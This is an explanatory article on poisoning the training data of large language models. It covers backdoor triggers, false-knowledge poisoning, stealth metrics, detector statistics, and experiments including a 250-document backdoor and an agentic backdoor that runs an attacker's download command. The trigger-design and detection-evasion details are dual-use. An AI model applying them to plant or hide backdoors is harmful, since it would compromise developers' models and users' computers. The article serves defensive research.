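# How stealthy data poisoning of large language models is, and how well defences detect it

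## Two ways to poison a language model's training data

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes or adds to a machine-learning system's training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are attractive targets because developers train them on enormous quantities of text written by strangers. Some poison ties bad behaviour to a hidden signal, and the model behaves normally until that signal appears in a request. Other poison teaches the model something false and needs no signal. The two kinds leave different traces, so a check that catches one can miss the other completely.

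### How training works, and where an outsider gets in

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts.

Most of a language model's training happens in pretraining. Developers gather text from across the internet, remove duplicates and some of the harmful material, and train the model on what remains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment written by more than 100 independent experts, says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. At each position in a text, the training software compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ,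 training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁). This formula has no term for truth, so the model learns from false sentences in the same way as from true ones. It is protected from the web's ordinary errors largely because correct statements tend to outnumber them.

Anyone who can publish on the web can try to add poisoned text to a model's training data. Publishers of training sets sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), note that an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace their content. Attackers can also post on sites they don't own. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines website comment sections and puts the chance of inclusion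 in the final training text at 0.13%. For scale, 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies most open training sets, is more than all of Wikipedia contributes to one of those sets. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported on a campaign that asks website owners to feed faulty computer code to the programs that collect training data.

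A pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on a much smaller collection of questions paired with good answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, makes the model generally helpful or suits it to a field such as radiology. To poison it, an outsider has to get bad examples into the collection. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that developers often gather this data from outside contractors, and an attacker could become one. They add that researchers know less about how practical this would be than about tampering with the web. An attacker could also go through public datasets or the records of an ordinary institution. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning*, observe that most fine-tuning data from hospitals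 is already prone to errors, which makes deliberate errors somewhat harder to notice.

In preference training, people compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they liked more probable. Some companies collect these ratings from paid annotators and also from ordinary users, through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat window. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) voted for false answers that a model had produced, and so got it to assert facts about an animal that does not exist. They dispute the usual view that preference training changes tone and manners but not factual knowledge. They also dispute the assumption that the buttons are low-risk, which developers have tended to make because users can't write the model's answers.

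Attackers can still poison a model's training data after its release. Developers keep fine-tuning the model, partly on user feedback, and each round brings in new text.

### What counts as data poisoning

The NIST taxonomy defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data. The attacker supplies text but cannot be sure the attack will work, because someone else chooses the model, mixes the poisoned text with clean data and runs the training.

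Model poisoning gives the attacker far more power than data poisoning. The attacker edits the weights directly or manipulates the training procedure, then offers the finished model to others, perhaps as a free download. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, complain that researchers use "poisoning" for both data and model poisoning. The distinction matters for stealth because results about one threat may not apply to the other. A model poisoner can train the model specifically to evade a known detector, and others may never see the poisoned text, if there was any.

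A third attack, often called "knowledge poisoning", involves no training. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. An attacker who plants a false document in that database can corrupt the answer without changing the model's weights. Deleting the document fixes the problem, whereas a falsehood in the weights can't be removed that way. Xie and colleagues suggest a private or hand-curated database as the defence. Below, "knowledge-based poisoning" always means false material in training data.

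### A backdoor and a false lesson

Suppose a seed company is fine-tuning a gardening assistant on 10,000 questions and answers, and a prankster has slipped in 100 of them.

In one version of the prank, the 100 questions are about all sorts of plants, but each contains the phrase "under a marmalade moon", and each answer ends by recommending a particular brand of wellington boots. The finished assistant gives sound advice about roses and leeks, but if a user types the phrase, it recommends the boots. The phrase is the trigger, the recommendation is the payload, and the planted behaviour that connects them is a backdoor.

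In the other version, called knowledge-based poisoning, all 100 questions ask about tomatoes and none contains an odd phrase. The answers say that tomatoes produce the most fruit in deep shade. If the prank works, everyone who asks about tomatoes gets bad advice. If each answer also explains that direct sun scorches the flowers before they can set fruit, the attack becomes rationale poisoning, in which a wrong answer comes with a plausible but wrong explanation.

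Fendley and colleagues use a notation that shows how similar the two kinds of poisoning are. The attacker replaces a clean training example (x, y), a question and its answer, with (T(x), L(y)), where T is a function that alters the question and L is a function that alters the answer. In the boots example, T inserts a phrase. In the tomato example, only the answer changes, so T(x) = x, which they call an identity trigger. The notation fits knowledge-based poisoning a little loosely, since an attacker may write new questions from scratch, but it shows why a detector that searches for triggers has nothing to find in the tomato example.

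The two attacks differ more fundamentally in what the model has to learn. Xie and colleagues describe a backdoor as a brand-new link. The model has seen little or nothing about marmalade moons, so no earlier training contradicts the link. But it has already learned a great deal of correct information about tomatoes in pretraining, which the poison has to overcome. Clean examples in the same fine-tuning data also counteract the poison. In the medical experiments by Xie and colleagues, correct examples on the targeted subject weakened the attack.

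A rough test for telling the two apart is therefore whether ordinary, honest text about the same thing would work against the poison. Many attacks fall between the two. A review by Fendley and colleagues describes experiments in which researchers taught models to associate James Bond or Joe Biden with positive sentiment. The name acts like a trigger, since the payload appears only when the name does. But ordinary text also mentions Biden often, and a model that reads every sentence about him as favourable has arguably learned something false about a subject. Other attackers have used a writing style, a sentence structure or a date as the trigger. The review also covers work in which researchers shifted a model's political views using a few hundred partisan answers, with no inserted phrase and not necessarily any false statement.

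The NIST taxonomy also blurs the line between the two kinds of poisoning. Its "targeted poisoning" category covers attacks that change a model's behaviour on particular queries, which sounds like the tomato case, but one of its examples for language models uses a trigger word. For detection, the label probably matters less than whether the signal is rare in ordinary text. A search for strange strings may find the marmalade moon, but it will not find a president's name.

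### Four places to look

A defender can notice poison in the data, during training, in tests of the finished model, or in use.

Data-level defences filter or rewrite examples before the model learns from them. The simplest is an integrity check, in which the publisher of a dataset releases a cryptographic fingerprint of each file so that anyone who downloads the file can confirm its contents haven't changed. This check cannot detect text that was already poisoned when the publisher collected it. Detecting that text requires a filter that can recognise poison, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poison in a large corpus may be very difficult. Filters built for general quality are not a substitute, because in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, a study of comment sections, replacing natural comments with adversarial ones had no significant effect on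 how much survived filtering.

During training, a developer could look for poisoned examples by checking each example's gradient, which measures how strongly and in what direction the example pushes the model's weights. Poisoned examples might push in an unusual direction. Xie and colleagues list gradient-based anomaly detection among possible defences against rationale poisoning but did not test it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts defences that act during tuning in a separate category.

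After training, developers run the model on standard test questions. They can also carry out a model audit, in which they search for planted behaviour by trying likely triggers or examining the model's internal workings. After release, the operator can screen incoming requests for triggers and outgoing answers for payloads. Vassilev and colleagues also recommend treating the model as an untrusted component, so that a bad output can do little damage even when nobody catches it.

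A company that downloads somebody else's model typically can't filter the training data or watch the training run, so it can rely only on tests and monitoring.

An attack can be hidden at one of these points and visible at another. The marmalade moon is easy to spot in the data, where the same odd phrase appears 100 times, but nearly invisible in tests, because no standard test contains it. Souly and colleagues note that typical evaluations can fail to detect backdoors because the malicious behaviour appears only under very specific conditions. *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？*, a November 2026 report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a backdoor that researchers planted in pretraining and that never fired on ordinary requests.

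The tomato poison is instead harder to spot in the training data and easier to detect in the finished model. Each example reads like normal gardening advice, so only a reader who knows about tomatoes would object. The finished model gives the wrong answer to anyone who asks, so a tester needs no secret phrase, just a few questions about tomatoes and the right answers to compare. But the tester has to think of asking about tomatoes. A broad exam may contain two questions on them out of several hundred, and wrong answers to those two would barely change the average score. This is a serious worry in medicine. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated planting medical misinformation in a popular web dataset.

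Backdoors are also easier to monitor for when a model is in use than poisoning that needs no trigger. A backdoor's trigger has to appear in the request for the attack to work, so an operator gets at least one chance to spot it. Without a trigger, an ordinary question, such as one about tomatoes, can draw a poisoned answer, and only the answer can reveal the attack.

### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each training example a suspicion score and flag everything above some threshold. A detector's true-positive rate is the share of poisoned examples it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean examples it flags. If a detector flags 90 of the 100 poisoned examples in the seed company's 10,000, along with 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, its true-positive rate is 90% and its false-positive rate is 5%.

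Only about 15% of the 585 examples the detector flagged are poison, and that share falls as poison gets rarer. If 250 documents out of 100 million were poisoned, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about a million clean documents to catch at most 250 poisoned ones. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to the flagged documents. A developer with more web text than it can use might discard them all, but nobody is going to read a million documents to check them. A hospital with 2,000 valuable records may be unwilling to lose even 5% of them.

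A stricter threshold catches more poison but also flags more clean text. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. If two poisoned examples score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the poisoned example scores higher in five of the six possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score poison as less suspicious than clean text. The same measures work for model audits, with whole models in place of training examples.

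AUROC can make a detector look more useful than it is, because it averages over thresholds that no sensible defender would use. For example, two very different detectors can both score 0.75. One ranks half the poison above every clean example and the rest at random among the clean examples, so a defender can remove half the poison without discarding any clean data. The other ranks all the poison above three quarters of the clean data but below the remaining quarter, so a defender would have to discard 25% of the clean data before catching a single poisoned example.

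## What "stealthy" means and how it is measured

Fendley and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on poisoning language models and found that researchers use "stealthy" to mean several things. Some mean that people and programs have trouble detecting the attack. Others mean that the attacker poisons only a few examples, that the model still performs normally on clean inputs, or that a human would agree with the labels on the poisoned examples. Of the 65 papers, 39 work on hiding the poisoned text or the model's behaviour, 28 on using less poison and 15 on keeping the labels correct, with some overlap.

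An attack can have some of these properties but not others. The marmalade-moon prank, for example, needs little poison and leaves ordinary answers intact, but it is easy to spot in the data.

"Stealthy" has more meanings than Fendley and colleagues list. They cite Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, for the "few poisoned examples" meaning, but that paper defines stealthiness as the share of a single text that the trigger takes up. One trigger word in a 200-word review would count as 0.5%. The attacker in that paper publishes a finished model, so the people who download it never see the training data, and the number of poisoned examples hardly matters. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, also consider whom the attack is hidden from. The company running a system might spot the trigger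 in a request, while an ordinary user might set off the backdoor by accident and complain.

### The formulas, and some repairs

Fendley and colleagues try to clear up the confusion by giving each property its own formula. This is a useful project, but several of the formulas don't compute what the paper describes.

In their notation, slightly simplified, D is a dataset of pairs (x, y). Many of the papers attack classifiers, which sort text into categories, so x might be a film review instead of a question, and y the label "positive" instead of an answer. The attacker selects some pairs, A_train from the training data and A_test from the test data. The poisoning step P changes each selected pair by applying T, which adds the trigger, and L, which changes the label. M is the poisoned model and M(x) is its output.

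The poison rate is the number of poisoned training examples divided by the number of all training examples:

PR = |A_train| / |D_train|

The poisoning rate measures how much of the data the attacker has to control, but it depends on whether examples or tokens are counted. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones, a rate of about 1%, but the poisoned examples were longer than average and made up 1.8% of the tokens. A tiny rate can also mean many poisoned examples in a huge dataset, and a low rate does not make those examples look less odd.

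The attack success rate is an average over the n poisoned test pairs in P(A_test):

ASR = (1/n) Σ F(y, M(x))

F is a success score between 0 and 1 that the attacker defines. In a targeted attack, F is 1 when the model gives the label the attacker wanted. In an untargeted attack, where any wrong label counts as success, F should be 1 when the output differs from the correct label. But P has already replaced the correct label with the attacker's. Suppose the attacker changes a positive review's label to "negative" and the model answers "negative". The output matches the stored label, so the formula scores a successful attack as a failure. Comparing the output with the original label fixes this.

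Attack success also needs a baseline, because a clean model may produce the payload too. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) argue that the backdoor is not the main reason why attacks triggered by writing style or sentence structure succeed so often. They propose measuring the difference in success rate between a poisoned and a clean model. For one trigger sentence that Yang and colleagues tested, the rates were 96% and 6%, so the poison accounts for about 90 percentage points.

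The definition of clean performance has a similar gap. Fendley and colleagues write that a poisoned model should closely match the original on clean data, but their formula contains no original model. It averages a performance score, CPF, over the m clean test pairs:

CPM = (1/m) Σ CPF(M(x), y)

The measure should be the difference in accuracy between the poisoned model and the clean one. If the poisoned model gets 93%, that is a small drop from 93.5% but a large one from 99%. Even this difference shows only whether the standard tests would make anybody suspicious.

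The formula for labels has the most problems. Fendley and colleagues call the measure human label disagreement and sum it over the poisoned training pairs in P(A_train):

HLD = Σ I(L(y), x)

I is 1 if the label matches the one a human would give to x, and 0 otherwise, so an attack whose labels are all correct gets the highest "disagreement". The sum is also a raw count, so it grows with the size of the attack. Because P has already applied L, the formula changes each label twice. This is harmless if L turns every label into "positive", but if L swaps "positive" and "negative", the second swap restores the original label, and I is evaluated on that label instead of the attacker's. The verbal definition is better matched by (1/k) Σ [1 − I(y, x)] over the k pairs in P(A_train), which is the share of poisoned examples whose final label a human would reject.

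Fendley and colleagues say they are the first to propose calculating this property, which other papers treat as a simple yes or no. But *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) had already reported a correct-label rate, based on three annotators' checks of 300 poisoned examples. This rate depends on who checks the labels, since an annotator who knows little about growing tomatoes might accept the answers in the tomato prank.

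Input stealthiness is the average of a naturalness score, SF, which runs from 0 to 1 and might reflect grammar or fluency:

IS = (1/n) Σ SF(x)

In words, the metric measures how well poisoned data avoids detection, and Fendley and colleagues consider it relevant only to data poisoning. The formula averages over P(A_test), the triggered inputs that the attacker sends to the finished model, rather than over the training examples that a data filter has to judge. This suits an operator who screens live requests, but it can mislead anyone cleaning a dataset.

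The formula also leaves out y, the answer. In the tomato prank the questions are ordinary, so the attack would score very well even if every planted answer were gibberish. A better formula would average over P(A_train) and score question and answer together. But an average can still make a careless attack look stealthier than it is. If 90 of the 100 poisoned examples are flawless and 10 are absurd, the score looks excellent, but a defender who notices the 10 has probably found the attack.

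Model stealthiness applies a similar idea to the finished model:

MS = γ(M, D)

The function γ is any test that takes a model and a dataset D and gives a score closer to 1 when the model seems less likely to be poisoned. A score of 0.7 means little without the scores of comparable clean models. The choice of D can matter too, since Fendley and colleagues' example of such a test relies on a pattern in the model's internal activity when it processes poisoned data, and a defender may not have any poisoned data.

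### One attack, opposite verdicts

Yang and colleagues planted two kinds of backdoor in BERT, an older and much smaller language model, which they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A rare word inserted into the review triggered one backdoor, and a sentence about having gone to see the film triggered the other.

To test whether an operator could spot the trigger, researchers deleted each word of a review in turn and recalculated the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts it. They flagged the 10% of words whose removal gave the lowest perplexity. To test whether ordinary users would set off the backdoor, they inserted fragments of the trigger sentence into clean reviews. A clean model scored 93.46% on the original task.

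| Trigger | Accuracy on clean reviews | Attack success rate | Trigger flagged | Backdoor set off by fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 93.33% | 96.33% | 99.96% | not applicable |
| Whole sentence | 93.41% | 95.97% | 0.04% | 63.85% |

Both attacks are very stealthy when judged by clean performance. But the operator would catch the rare word almost every time, and users would expose the sentence by accident, because film reviewers often mention watching films with friends. Yang and colleagues designed an attack that scored low on both counts, at 1% and 8%, so an attacker can avoid both kinds of exposure.

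Human and automated judgements of stealth can differ just as sharply. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) tested ten attacks on a film-review classifier, with seven students as judges. Each page mixed ten poisoned reviews with ten clean ones, and the students picked out those that looked wrong. One attack inserted a fixed phrase about a 3D movie, often in the middle of a sentence. It scored 0.939, the highest of the ten, on ParaScore, an automatic measure of how well a text preserves the original. The students missed only 22% of its poisoned reviews. Yet the best of the three automated defences in the main comparison cut the attack's success rate from 96% to just 61%, and another barely changed it.

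Another attack in the same experiment rewrote each review to fit a particular sentence structure. It was supposed to keep the labels correct, and its ParaScore was fairly high, at 0.911. But the rewriting often destroyed the reviews' meaning. When the students judged the sentiment of a small sample, their majority verdict matched the label only 18% of the time, compared with 93% for clean reviews.

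The best-hidden attack was a plain paraphrase with no particular style, which the students missed 94% of the time, but it succeeded only 11% of the time. An attack that barely works is easy to hide, so a stealth score means little without the attack's success rate.

Making an attack stealthier in one way can make it less stealthy in another. Fendley and colleagues describe an attack that reached a 90% success rate by poisoning 0.145% of a dataset with wrongly labelled examples. With correctly labelled examples, it needed to poison 1.5%, about ten times as much.

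### Proxies and detector tests

Many claims of stealth rest on proxies, such as low perplexity or unchanged performance on clean inputs, that should go along with being hard to detect. A detector test measures how much of the poison a filter or human readers actually catch.

*PoisonForge* relies on proxies alone to call its attack stealthy and "effectively invisible to standard evaluation". The attack is triggered by a kind of task rather than a specific phrase. For example, a poisoned model might include the word "Guatemala" when asked for a poem. Sun and colleagues measured the spillover rate, which is the share of answers to other tasks that contain the planted word. It averaged 0.47%, although two of the 12 models averaged more than 1.3%. Scores on three standard benchmarks differed from the original models' by an average of one percentage point.

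That fairly describes the finished model, but not the training data, and Sun and colleagues leave testing defences to future work. In the versions that plant a fixed word, they wrote it in capitals, and the more effective of those versions repeated it five times per example. The clean data contained no examples of the targeted task, so a reader who sorted the dataset by task would find that the only poems were the ten poisoned ones, each containing GUATEMALA five times.

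Proxies can also give conflicting results. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023), a security review, judges an attack's stealth and whether it preserves meaning by the rise in perplexity, the rise in grammar errors and the similarity to the original text. In the experiments of *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023), paraphrasing with a language model usually lowered perplexity and grammar errors, sometimes below those of the original text, but changed the text more than small insertions did, as measured by similarity to the original. In You and Lowd's results, the inserted 3D-movie phrase ranked best of the ten attacks on similarity and worst on perplexity.

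Similarity to the original text is an odd proxy for stealth, because a defender who inspects a dataset sees only the poisoned version and has no original to compare it with. No original exists if the attacker wrote the example from scratch.

Good proxy scores also don't mean that a detector will fail. *Punctuation Matters! Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Language Models* (2023) compared several attacks on news articles and found that inserting rare words gave the best results on perplexity, grammar and similarity. Yang and colleagues caught this same type of trigger in 99.96% of film reviews. The datasets differ, but a likely reason is that one strange word hardly changes the score of a whole article, whereas a detector that deletes words one at a time can isolate it.

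Detector tests are better evidence, but they can also mislead. Yang and colleagues flagged a tenth of the words in every text, so their 99.96% is a true-positive rate with no measured false-positive rate on clean texts. This limit also made long triggers hard to catch in short texts, because they counted a trigger sentence as detected only if they had flagged more than half its words. Tweets in their data averaged 17 words. Adding a ten-word trigger gives 27 words, of which they would flag two or three, but detection required six. The flagging limit and the detection threshold therefore largely explain their 0% detection rate for trigger sentences on Twitter.

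The students in You and Lowd's study had an easier job than real data reviewers, since they knew that poison was present, had practised on examples and saw pages that were half poison. Their 22% miss rate would probably be higher if only one example in a hundred were poisoned. For automated defences, You and Lowd report how often the attack still worked after each defence, which Fendley and colleagues would call persistence. This doesn't measure detection, because a defence can weaken a backdoor without identifying any poisoned examples, or find most of them and still leave enough for the attack to work.

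### What a filter can prove and what it can stop

Return to the corpus of 100 million documents with 250 poisoned ones, roughly the number that Souly and colleagues found sufficient for a simple backdoor. If a filter with a 1% false-positive rate catches 90% of the poison, it flags 225 poisoned documents along with the million or so clean ones, and the poisoned share of its flags is:

225 / (225 + 999,998) ≈ 0.02%

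About one flagged document in 4,400 is poisoned, compared with one in 400,000 before filtering. Poisoned documents are therefore about 90 times more common among flagged documents, but anyone who accuses a flagged document's writer of poisoning will still almost certainly be wrong. At a minute per document, reviewers would need about 74 hours to find each poisoned one.

The total number of flags doesn't reveal the poisoning either. The filter would flag about 1,000,000 documents in a clean corpus and about 1,000,220 in the poisoned one. Even if its errors were independent of one another, the total would typically vary by about 1,000 by chance, far more than the difference of 220. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0002%. Adding a second filter with the same error rates would raise the poisoned share of the documents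 flagged by both to about 2%, provided its errors were independent of the first filter's. Two filters that both flag unusual wording would not meet that condition.

A trainer who only wants a safe model can delete every flagged document without finding out which ones are poisoned. This removes 1% of the corpus and leaves 25 of the original 250 poisoned documents. If the attack needed close to 250, it will probably fail, and nobody will know that it happened.

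Even if a developer has text to spare, the harm from losing that 1% depends on what is in it, because a filter's mistakes are rarely random. A filter that flags strange wording may remove much of the poetry and dialect, which would make the model worse at both. An attacker can also adapt by planting more documents. If the filter misses one poisoned document in ten, planting 2,500 gets 250 past it, though that is ten times as many as the attacker would have to plant without the filter.

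## Backdoor triggers and the traces they leave

To plant a backdoor, an attacker usually has to train the model on many examples that pair the trigger with the payload. Anyone who has the training data also has these examples. How hard they are to notice depends mostly on how common the trigger is in ordinary text and how much clean data surrounds them.

### From strange strings to familiar names

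The trigger that is easiest to notice is a string that almost never occurs naturally, such as a nonsense word or a run of odd characters. It leaves a trace because it appears in every poisoned example and almost nowhere else. In the experiments of *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), software picked the trigger by searching for tokens that were frequent in poisoned examples and rare in clean ones. Defenders don't know which examples are poisoned, so they can't make that exact comparison, but they could compare a suspect dataset with a trusted one.

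Rare strings are also easily lost in rewriting. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested how well several kinds of poison survive this. A trigger string survived in 6.7% of documents and a payload of random characters in 1.2%, whereas fluent claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. A developer who rewrites text only to improve its quality would therefore destroy most rare-string backdoors. The unsafe answers paired with the trigger string, however, survived 70% of the time.

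A fixed phrase, such as "under a marmalade moon", consists of ordinary words, so a search for unusual words misses it. A program can find the repeated phrase by counting word sequences, but clean text also contains repeated phrases. In the seed company's 10,000 questions and answers, "in well-drained soil" could easily appear more often than the trigger. Somebody still has to read the list of common phrases and judge which ones look suspicious. A trigger phrase may also make a sentence read oddly, because the attacker has inserted it into text that was written without it.

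Some attackers use a sentence structure as the trigger. One well-known attack rewrites each poisoned example to open with a subordinate clause, followed by a comma, a subject and a verb, as in "When the nights turn cold, the leaves fall." The sentences are grammatical and no string repeats, so a defender would have to parse them and notice that one structure is too common, or that it appears with one output too often. But rewriting can damage a text's meaning, which can reveal the change. You and Lowd cite a review that called a film a "routine, harmless diversion" and was rewritten as "If it's routine, it's not there."

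A writing style can also serve as a trigger. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that rewrites text to sound like the Bible or poetry. Biblical language stands out in a film review but not in a web corpus, where biblical passages are normal. Broad styles also have characteristic vocabulary, such as "behold" or strings of hashtags, that a defender can search for.

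The students in You and Lowd's experiment found these triggers harder to spot than an inserted phrase. They missed 38% of the reviews with the planted sentence structure and 54% of those rewritten as tweets, compared with 22% of those with the fixed phrase. When the attack kept only the casual slang of the tweet style, they missed 64%.

The least conspicuous trigger is a subject that people write about anyway. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used the name James Bond to make a model judge negative texts as positive. They added 100 poisoned examples to roughly 5,000 training examples for tasks such as judging sentiment. A film review that mentions James Bond wouldn't look suspicious, so the main trace is the link between the name and the label "positive".

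Unpoisoned data also contains many links between a phrase and a label. For example, reviews that name a very bad film are nearly all negative. Other links arise by chance. If a dataset had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and 50,000 different names each appeared in ten of them, about 100 names would appear only in positive reviews or only in negative ones, even if no name had anything to do with sentiment. An attacker who uses 100 examples leaves a much stronger link than chance would, but a defender still has to distinguish it from the legitimate links.

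A wrong label can expose any of these attacks, because a reviewer checking the labels can catch the poisoned example without knowing the trigger. According to *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), most backdoor attacks on language models rely on wrong labels, while attacks with correct labels are harder and less studied.

Wan and colleagues found that poisoning was less effective when the poisoned examples were correctly labelled. With 100 wrongly labelled examples, the model misjudged 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned James Bond. With 100 correctly labelled ones, it misjudged 55.6%, and with 400 it misjudged 77.6%. The correctly labelled examples still left traces, as they tended to be only faintly positive and to repeat the name. One candidate sentence read, "The new James Bond somehow pairs James Bond with James Bond?"

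Checking labels is harder when the model writes free text, because a question can have many acceptable answers. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, study backdoors in which any question about a chosen politician or company gets a slanted answer. The question contains no inserted words. A single unfavourable answer about a politician is little evidence of an attack, but the backdoor leaves a trace because all the answers lean the same way.

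### 250 documents

Researchers used to describe a pretraining attacker as needing to control some percentage of the data. A fixed percentage of a huge corpus is a lot of text, so large models seemed relatively safe. Souly and colleagues tested whether they were by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard amount, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

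Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and several hundred random tokens, which were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. To test the backdoor, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably degraded at about that point.

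The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest training run, but this made little difference. For that model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%.

The same pattern held for other payloads and at other stages of training. Souly and colleagues taught a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to do the same, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

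Gibberish is a convenient payload for an experiment because researchers can measure it during pretraining. They can't do that with a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests, because a model without safety training may obey them anyway. But producing gibberish takes no skill, and a user who triggered it would notice at once. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison.

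They also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Their evidence on the German backdoor suggests it might not. As a stand-in for safety training, they fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. This reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and 100 such examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But these examples directly targeted the payload, and a real developer who did not know about it could choose them only by luck.

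### Hiding by being few

Each of the 250 documents begins as a normal passage and then turns into nonsense. Anyone who opened one would probably discard it, but the attacker is protected because nobody is likely to open one.

Suppose again that the corpus has 100 million documents. A reviewer who reads 10,000 of them at random has about a 2.5% chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned ones, which look like broken web pages. For a 50% chance, the reviewer would need to read about 277,000 documents, which would take more than two years of full-time work at a minute each.

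Programs can read every document, but they can't easily identify a trigger by its rarity or because it looks like gibberish. Plenty of surnames, usernames and product codes are as rare as a string that appears in 250 documents out of 100 million. Web text also contains gibberish from corrupted files, failed conversions and machine-generated junk pages. Souly and colleagues note that looking for anomalies can produce false alarms for this reason.

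The fine-tuning results show that poisoned examples are much harder to find in a larger dataset, even though they are just as strange and roughly as effective. If a dataset of 1,000 contained 90 poisoned examples, a reviewer who read 100 at random would almost certainly find some, but with the same 90 in a dataset of 100,000, the chance of finding any would be about 9%.

Detection is still possible. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, and the defender can then inspect the data and the model in whatever way seems useful. If the defender knows what to look for, a program can find 250 documents as easily as 250,000. A small count does defeat casual inspection and any method that needs the poison to be a visible share of the data.

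### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a much more dangerous payload, a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that carries out requests by writing commands for a computer to run.

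They compared two triggers. One was a rare string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an innocent request from someone who works there.

They also compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations were invented conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. Declarations were ordinary-looking technical documents that stated, as if it were fact, that the trigger calls for the command.

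The results for the largest model, after all its training, were:

| Trigger | Poison design | Prompts with any hit in 32 samples | Share of all samples with a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company file path | Declarations | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Company file path | Demonstrations | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | Declarations | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string | Demonstrations | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Because a language model's answers vary, Hu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one contained the malicious command. By this measure, the attack succeeded on roughly 92% of prompts. They argue that the measure is fair because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The chance of success on a single request was about one in two, which is still alarming for a command that gives an attacker control of the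 user's computer.

Success rose with model size. With declarations and the company file path, the any-hit rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The 51.9% is an average of three training runs that ranged from 24% to 84%, so the overall trend is more reliable than the individual rates.

The backdoor almost never activated without its trigger. On a standard test of 300 command-line requests, the finished agents never produced the malicious command. Hu and colleagues also removed the trigger from the tasks they had used to test the rare string. On these tasks, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples, or on at most 1% of prompts by the looser any-hit measure. Models trained without poison never produced it. Poisoned and unpoisoned models performed about equally well on ordinary tasks.

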